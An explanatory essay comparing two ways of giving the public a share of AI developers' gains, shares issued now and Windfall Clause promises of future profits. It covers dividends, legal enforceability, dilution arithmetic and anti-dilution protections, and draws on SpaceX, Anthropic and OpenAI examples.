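# Giving the Public Shares in AI Companies Now, or Promising It Future Profits

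## What is the difference between promising future profits and issuing shares now?

An AI developer that wants the public to share in its gains can promise the public part of its future profits or make the public a part-owner now. The best-known scheme of promises is the Windfall Clause, in which AI firms would commit in advance to donate a significant amount of any extremely large profits (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI models, chose ownership. In November it committed to put one newly issued share into every active Trump Account, a US investment account for a child under 18 (SpaceX, 2026).

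A promise of future profits and shares issued now can be worth the same on paper. The difference matters if the developer later becomes so rich and influential that nobody can easily make it pay, and the people who run it no longer want to. Any such scheme should be judged by what the public would still hold then.

### What a share is

A company owes money to banks, bondholders, suppliers, staff and the tax office. A share is a claim on whatever remains after they have all been paid. If a buyer pays $900 billion for everything a company has, and the company owes $100 billion, the shareholders divide $800 billion. If it owes $900 billion, they get nothing. There is no upper limit on what shareholders can receive, so a share in an AI developer might matter a great deal to people whose wages AI has undercut.

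If an AI developer with 950 million privately held shares issues 50 million new ones to the public for free, the public owns 5% of the resulting 1,000 million shares. If the company is worth $800 billion after its debts, each share is worth $800 and the public's stake is worth $40 billion. That value comes from the existing shareholders, whose shares were worth about $842 each before the issue and have each lost about $42. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, makes the same point about SpaceX's half of the gift, noting that the company creates the shares without raising any money and its existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares.

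Shares usually carry votes. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the managers, and they vote on some large decisions such as mergers. But a company can give different classes of shares different numbers of votes. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. By Lin's figures, Musk owns roughly 45% of the company but controls roughly 82% of the votes. This makes him a controlling owner, who can elect the whole board regardless of his portion of the profits. If the example company has such an owner, the public can't elect any directors with its 5%.

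Shareholders also get information about the company. Those in a listed US company get published, audited accounts, while those in a private company may get much less, often only a right to inspect certain records for a proper purpose.

Directors owe shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care, and a shareholder can sue directors who break them. Someone who holds only a promise of profits can generally sue only if the company breaks the promise's terms. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) considers letting firms that promise to share profits pay in stock instead of cash, and notes that managers would then owe fiduciary duties to the recipients.

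Two variants, trusts and warrants, come up often. In a trust, a trustee owns the shares and must manage them for somebody else's benefit. Companies use trusts for control as well as for money. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, is based on a special class of shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A warrant is a right to receive shares from the company at a set price, often only after a stated condition is met.

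### Why a shareholder cannot demand a dividend

A company's profit belongs to the company until its board declares a dividend, which is a payment of a certain amount per share out of the company's funds. The board may instead spend the money on data centres or keep it, so someone who owns 5% of the company doesn't necessarily receive 5% of its profits each year.

There are two reasons for the rule. The first is that creditors come before shareholders, so the law lets a company pay dividends only out of its surplus. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the surplus should already account for any binding windfall obligation, so a firm could not lawfully pay its shareholders the money it needed to meet that obligation. The second is that how much to reinvest is a business judgement, which courts mostly leave to directors. Courts rarely order a dividend, but in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919)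 the Michigan Supreme Court upheld an order for a large one after Henry Ford had stopped special payouts while the company had a large surplus. Once a board has declared a dividend, though, the company owes it as a debt.

If the example company earns $50 billion a year and its board retains all of it, the public receives no cash, perhaps for decades. The shares should gain value, but the public can turn that value into money only by selling them to another investor or back to the company, or by waiting for a takeover.

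A share mainly secures equal treatment with every other share of its class. If all the shares are of one class and the board declares a dividend of $10 a share, the private owners collect $9.5 billion and the public collects $500 million. The private owners cannot pay themselves that dividend without also paying the public. They may find other ways to take money out of the company, and the public's protection depends heavily on how many of those the law blocks. But the public's payment now depends on the owners wanting dividends for themselves rather than on anyone's generosity.

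### Creditors, contracting parties and people hoping for a gift

Suppose instead that the example company owed the public $40 billion, due on a set date. As a creditor, the public would rank ahead of every shareholder and could ask a court to seize assets if the company did not pay. But it would never get more than the $40 billion plus any interest, however large the company grew.

A contract to share future profits can make payment depend on a condition. If a company agrees to pay out 5% of its profits in any year in which they pass some threshold, it owes nothing until such a year arrives. The other party then becomes a creditor for that year's sum. That party must be a body that signed the agreement and can go to court to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues give this role to "distributors", organisations that would receive the money and pass it on. An ordinary citizen generally cannot sue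 on a contract she did not sign, unless it was meant to give her rights.

Someone who has only been promised a gift has the weakest legal claim. If a chief executive announces that the company will share its success with everyone, a court in a common-law country will not normally enforce the promise, because the public gave nothing in exchange for it. Courts may make an exception where people reasonably relied on a promise to their detriment, and some American courts enforce pledges to charities, but these exceptions are a weak basis for claiming billions of dollars. Once a donor has handed over a gift, however, it belongs to the recipient, and the donor cannot take it back after a change of mind.

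By this measure, SpaceX's gift was still a promise when the company announced it, because the children become owners only when the shares are delivered. SpaceX said it intended to make the contributions in the future and listed third-party and government approvals among the uncertainties. Lin reports that Musk said the company would transfer its shares in December 2026 and that his own matching shares would follow in June 2027.

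Anthropic's plan from the month before falls between a promise and a transfer. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund organised as a wholly owned company. Real shares back the commitment, but because Anthropic owns the fund, nobody outside the company holds anything until the fund gives something away. Musk replied, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public", as The New Indian Express reported in *Elon Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026). On the narrow question of ownership, he had identified a real difference.

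### The commitment problem

A company makes a promise of future profits when it needs goodwill, and the promise falls due when it may not need any.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that signing can help a firm attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, please its customers, and make governments less inclined to tax or expropriate it. They expect firms to sign partly because these benefits begin on the day of signing, while the costs come much later, if ever. This is a good reason, but the same delay weakens the arrangement, because the firm will already have had much of the benefit by the time payment is due. They add that a firm with a clear prospect of windfall profits becomes less likely to sign, so the promise is easiest to obtain when payment is furthest off.

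Suppose the example company had promised 5% of its profits instead of issuing shares, and years later it earns $400 billion and owes $20 billion. Let *q* be the chance that a court would make it pay, and *G* the value of the goodwill it would lose by refusing. Ignoring lawyers' fees and penalties, refusing costs an average of *q* × $20 billion + *G*, so a company that considers only its own interest pays if *G* is greater than (1 − *q*) × $20 billion. With honest and effective courts, at *q* = 0.9, the goodwill must be worth more than $2 billion for the company to pay, but at *q* = 0.2 it must be worth more than $16 billion. As the company's profits and power grow, it owes more while *q* and *G* fall, so it has less reason to pay.

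Companies sometimes keep their promises for other reasons. Google announced before it went public in 2004 that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues record that it followed through in 2005. But that was only a year later, when Google was newly listed and had good reason to care what investors thought of it.

A developer that issues shares now bears the cost while the goodwill is still worth having. A company that has promised money can default by doing nothing, but taking back value from people who already own shares requires action, such as a new stock issue, a merger, a contract with an affiliate or a change in the law. Many such steps need a board vote, leave a paper trail and may hurt other small shareholders, who could also sue. O'Keefe and colleagues, who support the Windfall Clause, seem to see the appeal of shares, since they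 suggest giving the distributors an ownership stake as one protection against a firm that tries to undermine enforcement. They would make this equity nonvoting, so the distributors would gain no say in who runs the firm.

The case for promises is that they are cheap, so a company can offer far more. Giving away 5% of the example company costs its owners $40 billion today. A promise that pays out only if profits become enormous, which is unlikely, costs them very little in expectation. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on that low cost both to persuade firms and to argue that directors may lawfully agree. The choice might be between a 20% promise with a one in five chance of being paid and a 5% stake with a four in five chance of surviving intact. With these invented figures, the public can expect 4% either way. Supporters of the two approaches disagree largely about the real probabilities, which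 nobody knows precisely.

### What dominance means

Dominance here means the economic and political position of a developer that no longer needs outside capital or goodwill and can influence the bodies that enforce its obligations.

The economic part is control of capital, prices and accounts. A company that can pay for its own expansion doesn't need to sell new shares, so it loses one reason not to cheat its existing shareholders. A dominant developer can also largely set what it charges customers and what its affiliates charge one another, and its managers have much control over which part of the group reports a profit. They can therefore partly control how much the company owes under any obligation that depends on reported profit.

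The political part is influence over legislators, regulators and courts. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that any firm rich enough to owe money under the Windfall Clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world. They write that it might defeat legal challenges, find loopholes nobody anticipated, or bribe, threaten or otherwise manipulate lawmakers, judges and witnesses. One remedy they propose is giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They do not claim that such measures would be enough, and in the shorter paper they concede that the Clause probably cannot by itself deal with a firm that intentionally flouts its legal commitments.

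Great wealth and political dominance don't always come together. A very rich developer might still lose in court, in which case a well-drafted contract could serve the public about as well as shares. Political dominance would weaken any arrangement, including shares, since a share is an entry in a register that has value because courts and officials respect it. But shares have the advantage that pension funds, employees and foreign investors hold the same kind of property under the same law, so a government that wanted to void only the public's shares would have to single them out.

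### Five ways a public claim can fail

In the example company, the public could lose its $40 billion stake, or the equivalent promise, in these ways:

1. The developer does not pay. It ignores or disputes its promise, or its board never declares a dividend.
2. The developer dilutes the public. If it issues another 1,000 million shares to insiders for nothing, the public's 50 million shares fall from 5% of the company to 2.5%, and from $40 billion to $20 billion.
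3. The controlling owner removes value. He might have the company license its best model to a business of his own for a token fee. The public still has its 5%, but if the company is now worth $200 billion the stake is worth $10 billion.
4. The holder sells, or comes under the developer's influence. Families may sell early because they need the money, and a public fund may end up with managers who owe their jobs to the developer's friends.
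5. The law changes. A legislature cancels the shares, taxes the gains away or strips the holders of their right to sue.

A company can refuse to pay the public more easily if it has promised future profits than if it has issued shares, because owners who withhold dividends from public shareholders also withhold them from themselves. Dilution is a risk only with shares, because a contract for 5% of profits stays at 5% however many shares the company issues.

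## What is a promise of future profits worth to the public?

A promise of future profits is worth the amount the company would owe, multiplied by the chance that it ever owes it and by the chance that it then pays. The Windfall Clause is the most detailed proposal of this kind, and most of the published argument about whether such a promise would hold is about that proposal.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

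The distributor that signs the contract with the company could take several forms. The options O'Keefe and colleagues sketch include a fund whose expert managers make grants to improve welfare worldwide and a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

The company's debt for a year would depend on its pre-tax profit as a percentage of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

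| Annual profit as a percentage of world output | Portion of the profit in that band that the company pays |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would pay nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total would be about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

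These thresholds are very high. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing firm above 0.1%, the Saudi state oil company Aramco, and none in history above 1%. If world output were $110 trillion, a developer with $500 billion in annual profit would owe only $3.9 billion. People who lose their wages to AI might need the money long before any developer's profits reach the 20% band.

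The 1% band has a legal purpose, because small early payments would be evidence that the company intended the contract to bind it. They would also give the distributor some practice. But they would be weak evidence of how the company would behave later, since paying $3.9 billion to protect its reputation is much easier than paying $488 billion.

### What it costs the company and what the public gets

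O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Using a discount rate of 10% a year, they estimate the promise's present cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think directors could lawfully sign such a promise because American courts judge a decision by its likely cost when the directors made it, and goodwill might repay a cost of that size.

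They argue that a promise costing the company $649 million could be worth much more to the public, which need not discount the future as steeply as shareholders do. This seems right. Their method counts a dollar paid in 2060 as little more than one cent in 2019, even though the money would arrive when many people had lost their jobs and needed it more. But the $649 million also assumes that the company always pays.

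Suppose a developer has promised the public 10% of any annual profit above $500 billion. It has a 5% chance of making $1 trillion a year in profit, and will otherwise make less than $500 billion. If it succeeds, it will owe the public $50 billion a year. The promise therefore has an expected value of $2.5 billion a year if the developer is certain to pay what it owes, but only $0.75 billion if the chance that it would pay is 30%.

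The 30% has to be the chance that the developer pays once it has become that rich. Its record of keeping promises as an ordinary company is weak evidence about this. Shares with a claim on 1.9% of profits and an 80% chance of surviving intact would have about the same expected value as the promise in the trillion-dollar case, counting profits the board keeps in the company. The shares would also be worth something if the company earned only $400 billion.

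There is still a good case for the promise. It costs the company little, and current investors keep their full percentage until the company succeeds. If the company fails, the public loses nothing. This is a large advantage over having the government buy shares, since taxpayers could lose the whole purchase price, but a much smaller one over having the company give shares away, since those also cost the public nothing.

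The promise may deter investors. Other things being equal, they would prefer a developer that hasn't signed to one that has, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this could help a less public-spirited firm win. Their best answer is to let the company pay in stock, so that it can sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim on the windfall than the distributor's. This would help the company raise money at the public's expense.

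### Who could sue

Suppose the developer now owes $50 billion and refuses to pay.

The distributor can sue, and so can citizens if the contract was meant to give them rights. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets them sue if the contract says they can, or if the term is meant to benefit a person or class that the contract identifies. The contract could therefore let every citizen sue, but $50 billion is only about $150 for each American, and few people would hire a lawyer over that, though class actions might help. A single distributor with a claim to the whole sum has much more reason to sue.

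The public then depends on the distributor's managers. If the distributor is an American charity and its managers decide not to sue, usually only a state attorney general can take them to court, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's charter gives an outside body the right to monitor the managers and sue them. This would be easy to add and seems clearly worth having.

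The distributor must also show that the promise is binding. If it gave something in return, such as publicity for the company's donations, it has an ordinary contract. If it gave nothing, it may still succeed in much of the United States. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, treats a pledge to charity as binding without proof that anyone relied on it, but California and New York require some reliance. English courts enforce a one-sided promise if the company makes it in a deed, a document signed with particular formalities.

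### What the distributor would have to prove

The most detailed criticism of the Clause's enforceability is *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law that a law student posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It concludes that the distributor would often have no satisfactory remedy, so a rational developer would probably default.

Damages in English law aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. When that depends on events that never happened, the court estimates how likely they were, but it ignores any chance that is no more than "remote speculation". If a developer breaks the contract years before any windfall, the distributor must persuade a judge that the developer had a real chance of earning more than 1% of world output. The judge may find this outlandish and award very little.

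The argument is much weaker once the profits exist. The post concedes in a note that a court would be unlikely to doubt a windfall that had already happened. The distributor would not need damages, because it could sue for a debt, as a landlord does for unpaid rent. The English Court of Appeal explained in *Jervis v Harris* (1996) that a person claiming a debt doesn't have to prove a loss. The post sets debt claims aside on the ground that the sums would always be too speculative, but this seems wrong for a year in which the company has published audited profits.

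Courts can do more about even an early breach than the post suggests. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld damages for a woman who had lost the chance to compete for one of twelve acting jobs. In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of $113 million for lost profits on a smallpox drug that was still in development when the breach occurred. The claimant had to show with reasonable certainty that it had suffered a loss, but could estimate the amount. A judge might not reason the same way about tens of billions of dollars.

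The post suggests letting a panel of agreed experts value the lost chance, or stating in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. It acknowledges that the developer would push for sceptical experts and would know more about its own models than the experts did, and that an English court might strike out the contract's statement as a penalty.

### When a court would order the company to perform

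A court can sometimes order a party to keep its promise rather than pay compensation. Courts usually reserve this remedy, called specific performance, for cases where money is an inadequate substitute. According to the post, English judges would probably be reluctant to order it for the Windfall Clause because the clause is itself a promise of money. They would refuse if the distributor had given nothing in return for the promise, even if the company had signed a deed.

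For sums already due, a judgment on the debt has much the same effect as an order to perform the promise. For future years, *Beswick v Beswick* (1967) is some helpful precedent. The House of Lords ordered a man to keep up the weekly payments he had promised for his uncle's widow, because damages would have been nominal. The post points out that a promise to issue a unique class of shares would be easier to enforce by such an order, since the distributor couldn't buy them elsewhere.

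Delaware courts are more willing to order a party to carry out a contract when commercial parties have agreed in advance to allow such orders. Twitter relied on such a term in 2022 when it sued Elon Musk to make him complete his $44 billion purchase, and he completed it before the trial. So being extremely rich doesn't by itself let someone ignore a contract. But Twitter had a signed agreement with a precise price, and nobody seriously expected Musk to defy the court.

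### Moving the technology out of reach

A well-advised developer would probably try to arrange its business so that it never owed a payment, rather than wait until one was due and refuse to pay.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm that sells its AI business to a company that hasn't signed the Clause. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion and the Clause would take $2 trillion of that. The sale price counts as profit, so the Clause would take two-thirds of it too. Shareholders would therefore gain nothing by selling for $3 trillion and would lose by accepting less.

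This works if the buyer pays the firm in full and everyone knows what the business is worth. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes a sale where neither condition holds. A large shareholder privately believes that one unit of the company has an 80% chance of triggering the Clause soon. He makes the company sell the unit to a second company for shares in that second company, and the first company gives those shares to its own shareholders as a dividend. The shareholders still own part of the unit's future, but the distributor's contract is with the first company, which no longer has the technology.

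English law lets a court reverse a sale for significantly less than the asset was worth if the seller meant to keep it out of a claimant's reach. But the distributor would have to prove what the unit was worth when hardly anyone believed in it, and the court would protect later buyers who had acted in good faith. If the public had owned 5% of the first company instead, it would have received 5% of the dividend and kept an interest in the technology.

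The companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, recommends prohibiting specific acts, such as transferring intellectual property without first warning the distributor, so that the distributor has time to seek an injunction. It advises against relying on a general duty of good faith, which American law reads into contracts but English judges have traditionally resisted. According to the post, developers might also escape their promises if many of them publicly adopted the Clause together. The UK competition authority might treat this as an unlawful arrangement between competitors, which would make the promises void in English law. That seems unlikely, but a developer that owed $50 billion would have good reason to argue it.

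The AI researcher Jan Leike quantified this incentive in a 2020 critique, reproduced in part in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He wrote that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Clause for a single year. That would be true only if the Clause took nearly all of the profits. Under the illustrative schedule, with world output at $85 trillion, the company would owe about $2.8 trillion. His point still holds, because no distributor could match legal spending of even a small fraction of that amount.

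### Changing the contract, and bankruptcy

The company and the distributor can normally amend or cancel their contract by agreement. If outsiders have enforceable rights under it, English and American law limit such changes once the outsiders have accepted or relied on those rights, although the contract can reserve a power to change them. If only the distributor has rights, its managers could settle the $50 billion claim for much less. They must act in the charity's interest, but this is a weak protection when the case is hard to win. If the chance of winning were 30%, a settlement of $15 billion would look reasonable, since that is 30% of the claim.

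O'Keefe and colleagues would also let a company ask for an appropriate tax to replace the Clause, so that it doesn't pay twice. This is fair to the company, but it creates another way out of the promise, because a developer with enough political influence might obtain a mild tax and then claim to have done its part. They suggest an independent global body could decide whether the tax is good enough.

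Shareholders might try to block the payment too. O'Keefe and colleagues think a challenge would fail in Delaware, where shareholders would generally have to bring it within three years of the contract's signing. Payments after that would not count as new wrongs, because the company would already be legally obliged to make them.

If the company went bankrupt, the distributor would normally be an unsecured creditor for any money already due. Suppose the company had $200 billion of assets and owed $140 billion to secured lenders, $50 billion to the distributor and $50 billion to other unsecured creditors. After the secured lenders were paid in full, the distributor and the other unsecured creditors would get $30 billion each, and the shareholders would get nothing. The distributor could expect very little for future years, because the court would have to value profits that a bankrupt company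 was unlikely to earn.

A promise to deliver stock would do worse in an American bankruptcy. The law generally ranks claims for damages over a company's own common shares alongside the shares themselves, so the public would lose its priority because of the same feature that makes a stock promise easier to enforce while the company is healthy. But a company that earns a trillion dollars a year is unlikely to go bankrupt, so the distributor's rank would matter mainly if the owners had already moved the business elsewhere and left the company that signed the promise as a shell.

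### Would competition make the promise credible?

Companies might also want a Windfall Clause because it makes competition between them safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explores this by adding the Clause to Stuart Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model of an AI race.

Each firm in the model has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a firm less likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. A firm values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. Firms give up more safety to get ahead when *e* is higher.

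Under the Clause, the winner gives a fraction *t* of the prize to good causes. Firms get some satisfaction from these donations, but less than from keeping the money, so a donated prize is worth 1 − *d* to each firm, whether it wins or loses. If *t* = 1, the whole prize is donated, so no firm gains by rushing and every firm chooses full safety.

For two firms with *e* = 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the model's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 per firm without the Clause. With a full pledge there is no disaster and each firm gets 1 − *d*, so both prefer to sign if *d* is below about 0.42. Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous and widens the range of *d* over which firms would sign. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signatories from being undercut, but one holdout is enough to keep the pledge from binding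 anyone.

Bova and colleagues call such a Clause credible because firms that later learn who is ahead usually still prefer keeping it to having no Clause, although the leader would like a weaker one. That argument only covers the period before a firm wins. Once a firm has won, it has already benefited from its rivals' caution. It gets 1 − *td* if it pays and 1 if it refuses, so with a full pledge (*t* = 1) and *d* = 0.4, it gains 40% of the value of the prize by refusing. The model doesn't include a stage at which the winner can refuse. Bova and colleagues recognise that a winner might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, and hope that the benefits of the Clause will push firms to find a way to bind themselves.

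If firms expect the winner to default, much of the safety benefit also disappears. Suppose *d* = 0.2 and everyone thinks there is a 30% chance that the winner will honour a full pledge. By the same formulas, the pledge then lowers the risk of disaster from 23% to about 17%, whereas a fully trusted pledge would lower it to zero. Firms in the model therefore have a reason to want an enforceable promise, but the model doesn't include a way to enforce one.

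### Anthropic's founders and employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values the pledge at $112 billion at the price of the company's November share offering. A month earlier, Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026) had valued all of their stock at about $99 billion at the latest private price, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. The pledge's value had grown by more than $30 billion, although the share pledged was still 80%. Unlike a fixed sum, a pledge of equity grows with the company's success, but it would shrink just as easily if the share price fell.

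The pledge is legally very weak. Sataua reports that the company's filing calls it voluntary and revocable, so a charity could hardly claim to have relied on it. The founders could have made a firmer commitment, such as the Founders Pledge, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention. It binds technology entrepreneurs to give charities a percentage of what they make when they sell their shares.

The founders may well keep their word, and KSL reports that at least one of them planned to donate within weeks of the listing. But it also quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Each founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). If one of them changed their mind after the company became dominant, they would keep the 192 million shares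 they had pledged.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also matches employees' donations at up to three to one. An employee can make a gift final by transferring shares to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The charity becomes the legal owner and the employee can only recommend how to use the money, so neither the employee nor Anthropic can take the shares back. It is unclear how many shares Anthropic's staff had transferred this way by the time of the listing. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, which means much of their giving is also still an intention. Even after shares reach a fund, US law sets no deadline for passing the money on to the causes it is meant for.

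## How much of a public stake is left after later share issues?

A company's board can usually issue new shares up to the maximum its charter authorises. Each issue lowers the percentage held by everyone who gets none of the new shares, but it makes them poorer only if the company sells the shares for less than they are worth.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Someone who holds *s* shares out of *N* owns *s*/*N* of the company. After the company issues *n* new shares to other people, the same holder owns *s*/(*N* + *n*).

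Suppose the example company, worth $800 billion, sells 250 million new shares to investors at the fair price of $800 each. The public's 50 million shares fall from 5% of the company to 4%. But the sale brings in $200 billion in cash, so the company is now worth $1,000 billion. Each share is still worth $800, and the public's stake is still worth $40 billion.

Now suppose the company issues a further 250 million shares to insiders at $100 each. The $25 billion it receives raises its value to $1,025 billion, divided among 1,500 million shares worth about $683 each. The public's stake falls to 3.33% of the company, worth about $34.2 billion. The insiders have paid $25 billion for shares worth about $171 billion.

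Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, give a formula for the fraction of their wealth that outside shareholders lose in such an issue:

loss = *d* × (1 − *k*) × *i*/(1 + *i*)

Here *d* is the discount on the new shares and *i* is the number of new shares divided by the number of old ones. Outsiders need to buy some of the new shares to keep their percentage, and *k* is the fraction of those that they buy. In the insider sale *d* is 0.875, *k* is 0 and *i* is 0.2, so the public loses 14.6% of $40 billion, or $5.8 billion. If the law sets no limits, a controlling owner can issue himself an enormous number of shares for almost nothing, and the loss approaches 100%. Pre-emptive rights, which let existing holders buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, move *k* towards 1. Minimum-price rules limit *d*, and some countries require outside shareholders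 to approve issues above a certain size, often 20%.

Dilution at fair prices also adds up. If the company issued new shares five times, each time increasing the total by a quarter, the public's 5% would fall to about 1.6%. The public would have a smaller share of the votes and of any later windfall. Whether its stake would also be worth less would depend on how well the company had used the investors' cash.

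AI developers do raise money on this scale. OpenAI raised more than $120 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands its record funding round to over $120 billion*. The financing valued the company at $852 billion including the new money, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. If all of the new money bought new shares, the investors got about 14% of the company, and anyone who owned 5% and didn't take part would have been left with about 4.3%. The same arithmetic applies to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, which received a 26% stake in 2025, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

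### Staff, lenders, preferred shareholders and acquisitions

A company can dilute the public's stake without selling shares for cash. Many technology companies pay staff partly in stock. If the example company increased its share count by 3% a year to do this, the public's 5% would become about 3.7% after ten years. This is a fair exchange if the work is worth as much as the shares, but a board could also use stock pay to give a controlling owner a very large award.

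With convertible debt, the dilution comes later. Suppose a lender provides $50 billion and may exchange the debt for 50 million shares, at $1,000 each. If the company does badly, the lender asks for its money back. If the shares are worth $2,000 when the loan falls due, the lender takes the shares instead. The public's stake then falls from 5% of the company to 4.8%, and its value falls from $100 billion to about $97.6 billion. That loss may be a reasonable price for a cheaper loan, but the public bears it only if the company succeeds.

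Issuing preferred shares can reduce the value of the public's stake even if the new shares aren't sold cheaply. Preferred shares often carry a liquidation preference, the right to receive a certain sum before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company closes or, under many charters, is sold. Suppose the investors who paid $200 billion for 250 million shares had a preference for that amount, and the company was later sold for $400 billion. As ordinary shareholders, they would get 20% of the price, or $80 billion, and the public would get $16 billion. With the preference, they would get $200 billion and the public would get $10 billion.

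Preferred shareholders can usually convert their shares into common ones. They would do so if the company sold for $8 trillion, because their 20% stake would be worth $1.6 trillion, far more than their $200 billion liquidation preference. An ordinary preference therefore costs the public most when the developer does poorly. But a board could give insiders a preference of ten times what they paid, which could take up most of the sale price even in a very successful sale.

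A company can also buy another business with its own shares. If the example company issued 250 million shares, worth $200 billion, to buy a start-up worth $50 billion, its share price would fall to $680 and the public's stake would fall to $34 billion. If the controlling owner also owned the start-up, he would get cheap shares without the company announcing a low price.

### What each protection would restore

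An anti-dilution right restores some or all of what a shareholder loses when a company issues new shares. The table compares the main kinds after the insider sale at $100 a share. Just before that sale, the public had 50 million shares worth $40 billion.

| Protection | What the public gets | Stake afterwards | Value afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 3.33% | $34.2 billion |
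| Pre-emptive right | The chance to buy 10 million shares at $100 | 4% | $40 billion, after deducting the $1 billion paid |
| Weighted average | 8.5 million free shares | 3.88% | $39.8 billion |
| Full ratchet | 350 million free shares | 21.6% | $221.6 billion |
| Fixed 5% top-up | 26.3 million free shares over both issues | 5% | $51.3 billion |

The weighted average and the full ratchet are formulas in venture capital contracts. The figures for them assume that the public holds convertible preferred shares with a starting price of $800.

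### Pre-emptive rights

Many countries give shareholders pre-emptive rights to buy newly issued shares by default, but the United States no longer does, so a holder of shares in an American company usually needs a contract to get them. The model investors' agreement from the US venture capital association, NVCA (2025), requires the company to offer new shares to its major investors, who have 20 days to accept. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) calls NVCA's model documents the industry benchmark.

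A pre-emptive right is little use to a holder without the cash to buy new shares. To keep its 5% when the example company sells 250 million shares at $800, the public would have to pay $10 billion. A child with one share would have the right to buy a quarter of another. An optional clause in the agreement would also permanently end the right for any investor that fails even once to buy its full allocation.

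A tradable right solves much of this problem. In the insider sale, the right to pay $100 for a share that will be worth $683 is worth $583. The public could sell its rights to 10 million shares for $5.8 billion, which is exactly what it loses through dilution, though its percentage stake would still fall. A public holder that accepts a pre-emptive right should therefore insist on being able to sell it.

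Even a holder with cash may not know whether to buy. In *Cheap-Stock Tunneling Around Preemptive Rights*, Fried and Spamann consider insiders who know what the shares are worth and outsiders who don't. Suppose the example company offers everyone new shares at $800. If the insiders know of an unannounced model that makes each share worth $1,600, the public loses by refusing. But if each share is worth only $400 and the insiders want the money for a project that benefits them, the public loses by accepting. Fried and Spamann show that some outsiders won't buy even when the shares are cheap. This problem may be severe at an AI developer, whose managers can know a great deal about a model months before anyone else.

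An offer the public can't use may even weaken its position in court. Fried (2021), in *Rights Offers and Delaware Law*, says courts applying Delaware law often regard an issue open to all shareholders as equal treatment, so those who didn't take part struggle to claim that insiders bought underpriced shares. Fried thinks courts should look harder at whether the price was fair. Until they do, the public would be safer with a veto over share sales to insiders, or a rule requiring an independent appraiser to approve the price.

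### Formulas based on price

Venture capital investors usually hold preferred shares, which convert into common shares at a set conversion price. If an investor paid $800 a share, each preferred share becomes one common share at a conversion price of $800, or two if that price falls to $400. Anti-dilution formulas lower the conversion price when the company later sells shares for less than that price. The public would need preferred shares to benefit from these formulas, and since it would have paid nothing for them, the charter would have to state a starting conversion price.

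Under a full ratchet, the conversion price falls to the new issue price. In the insider sale it would fall from $800 to $100, so the public's 50 million preferred shares would convert into 400 million common shares. Selling even one share at $100 would lower the conversion price just as much. The adjustment far more than compensates the public, and it takes value from every other shareholder, including those who had no part in the cheap sale.

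The weighted average takes account of how many cheap shares the company sold. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter last updated in 2023, uses this formula:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (*A* + *B*)/(*A* + *C*)

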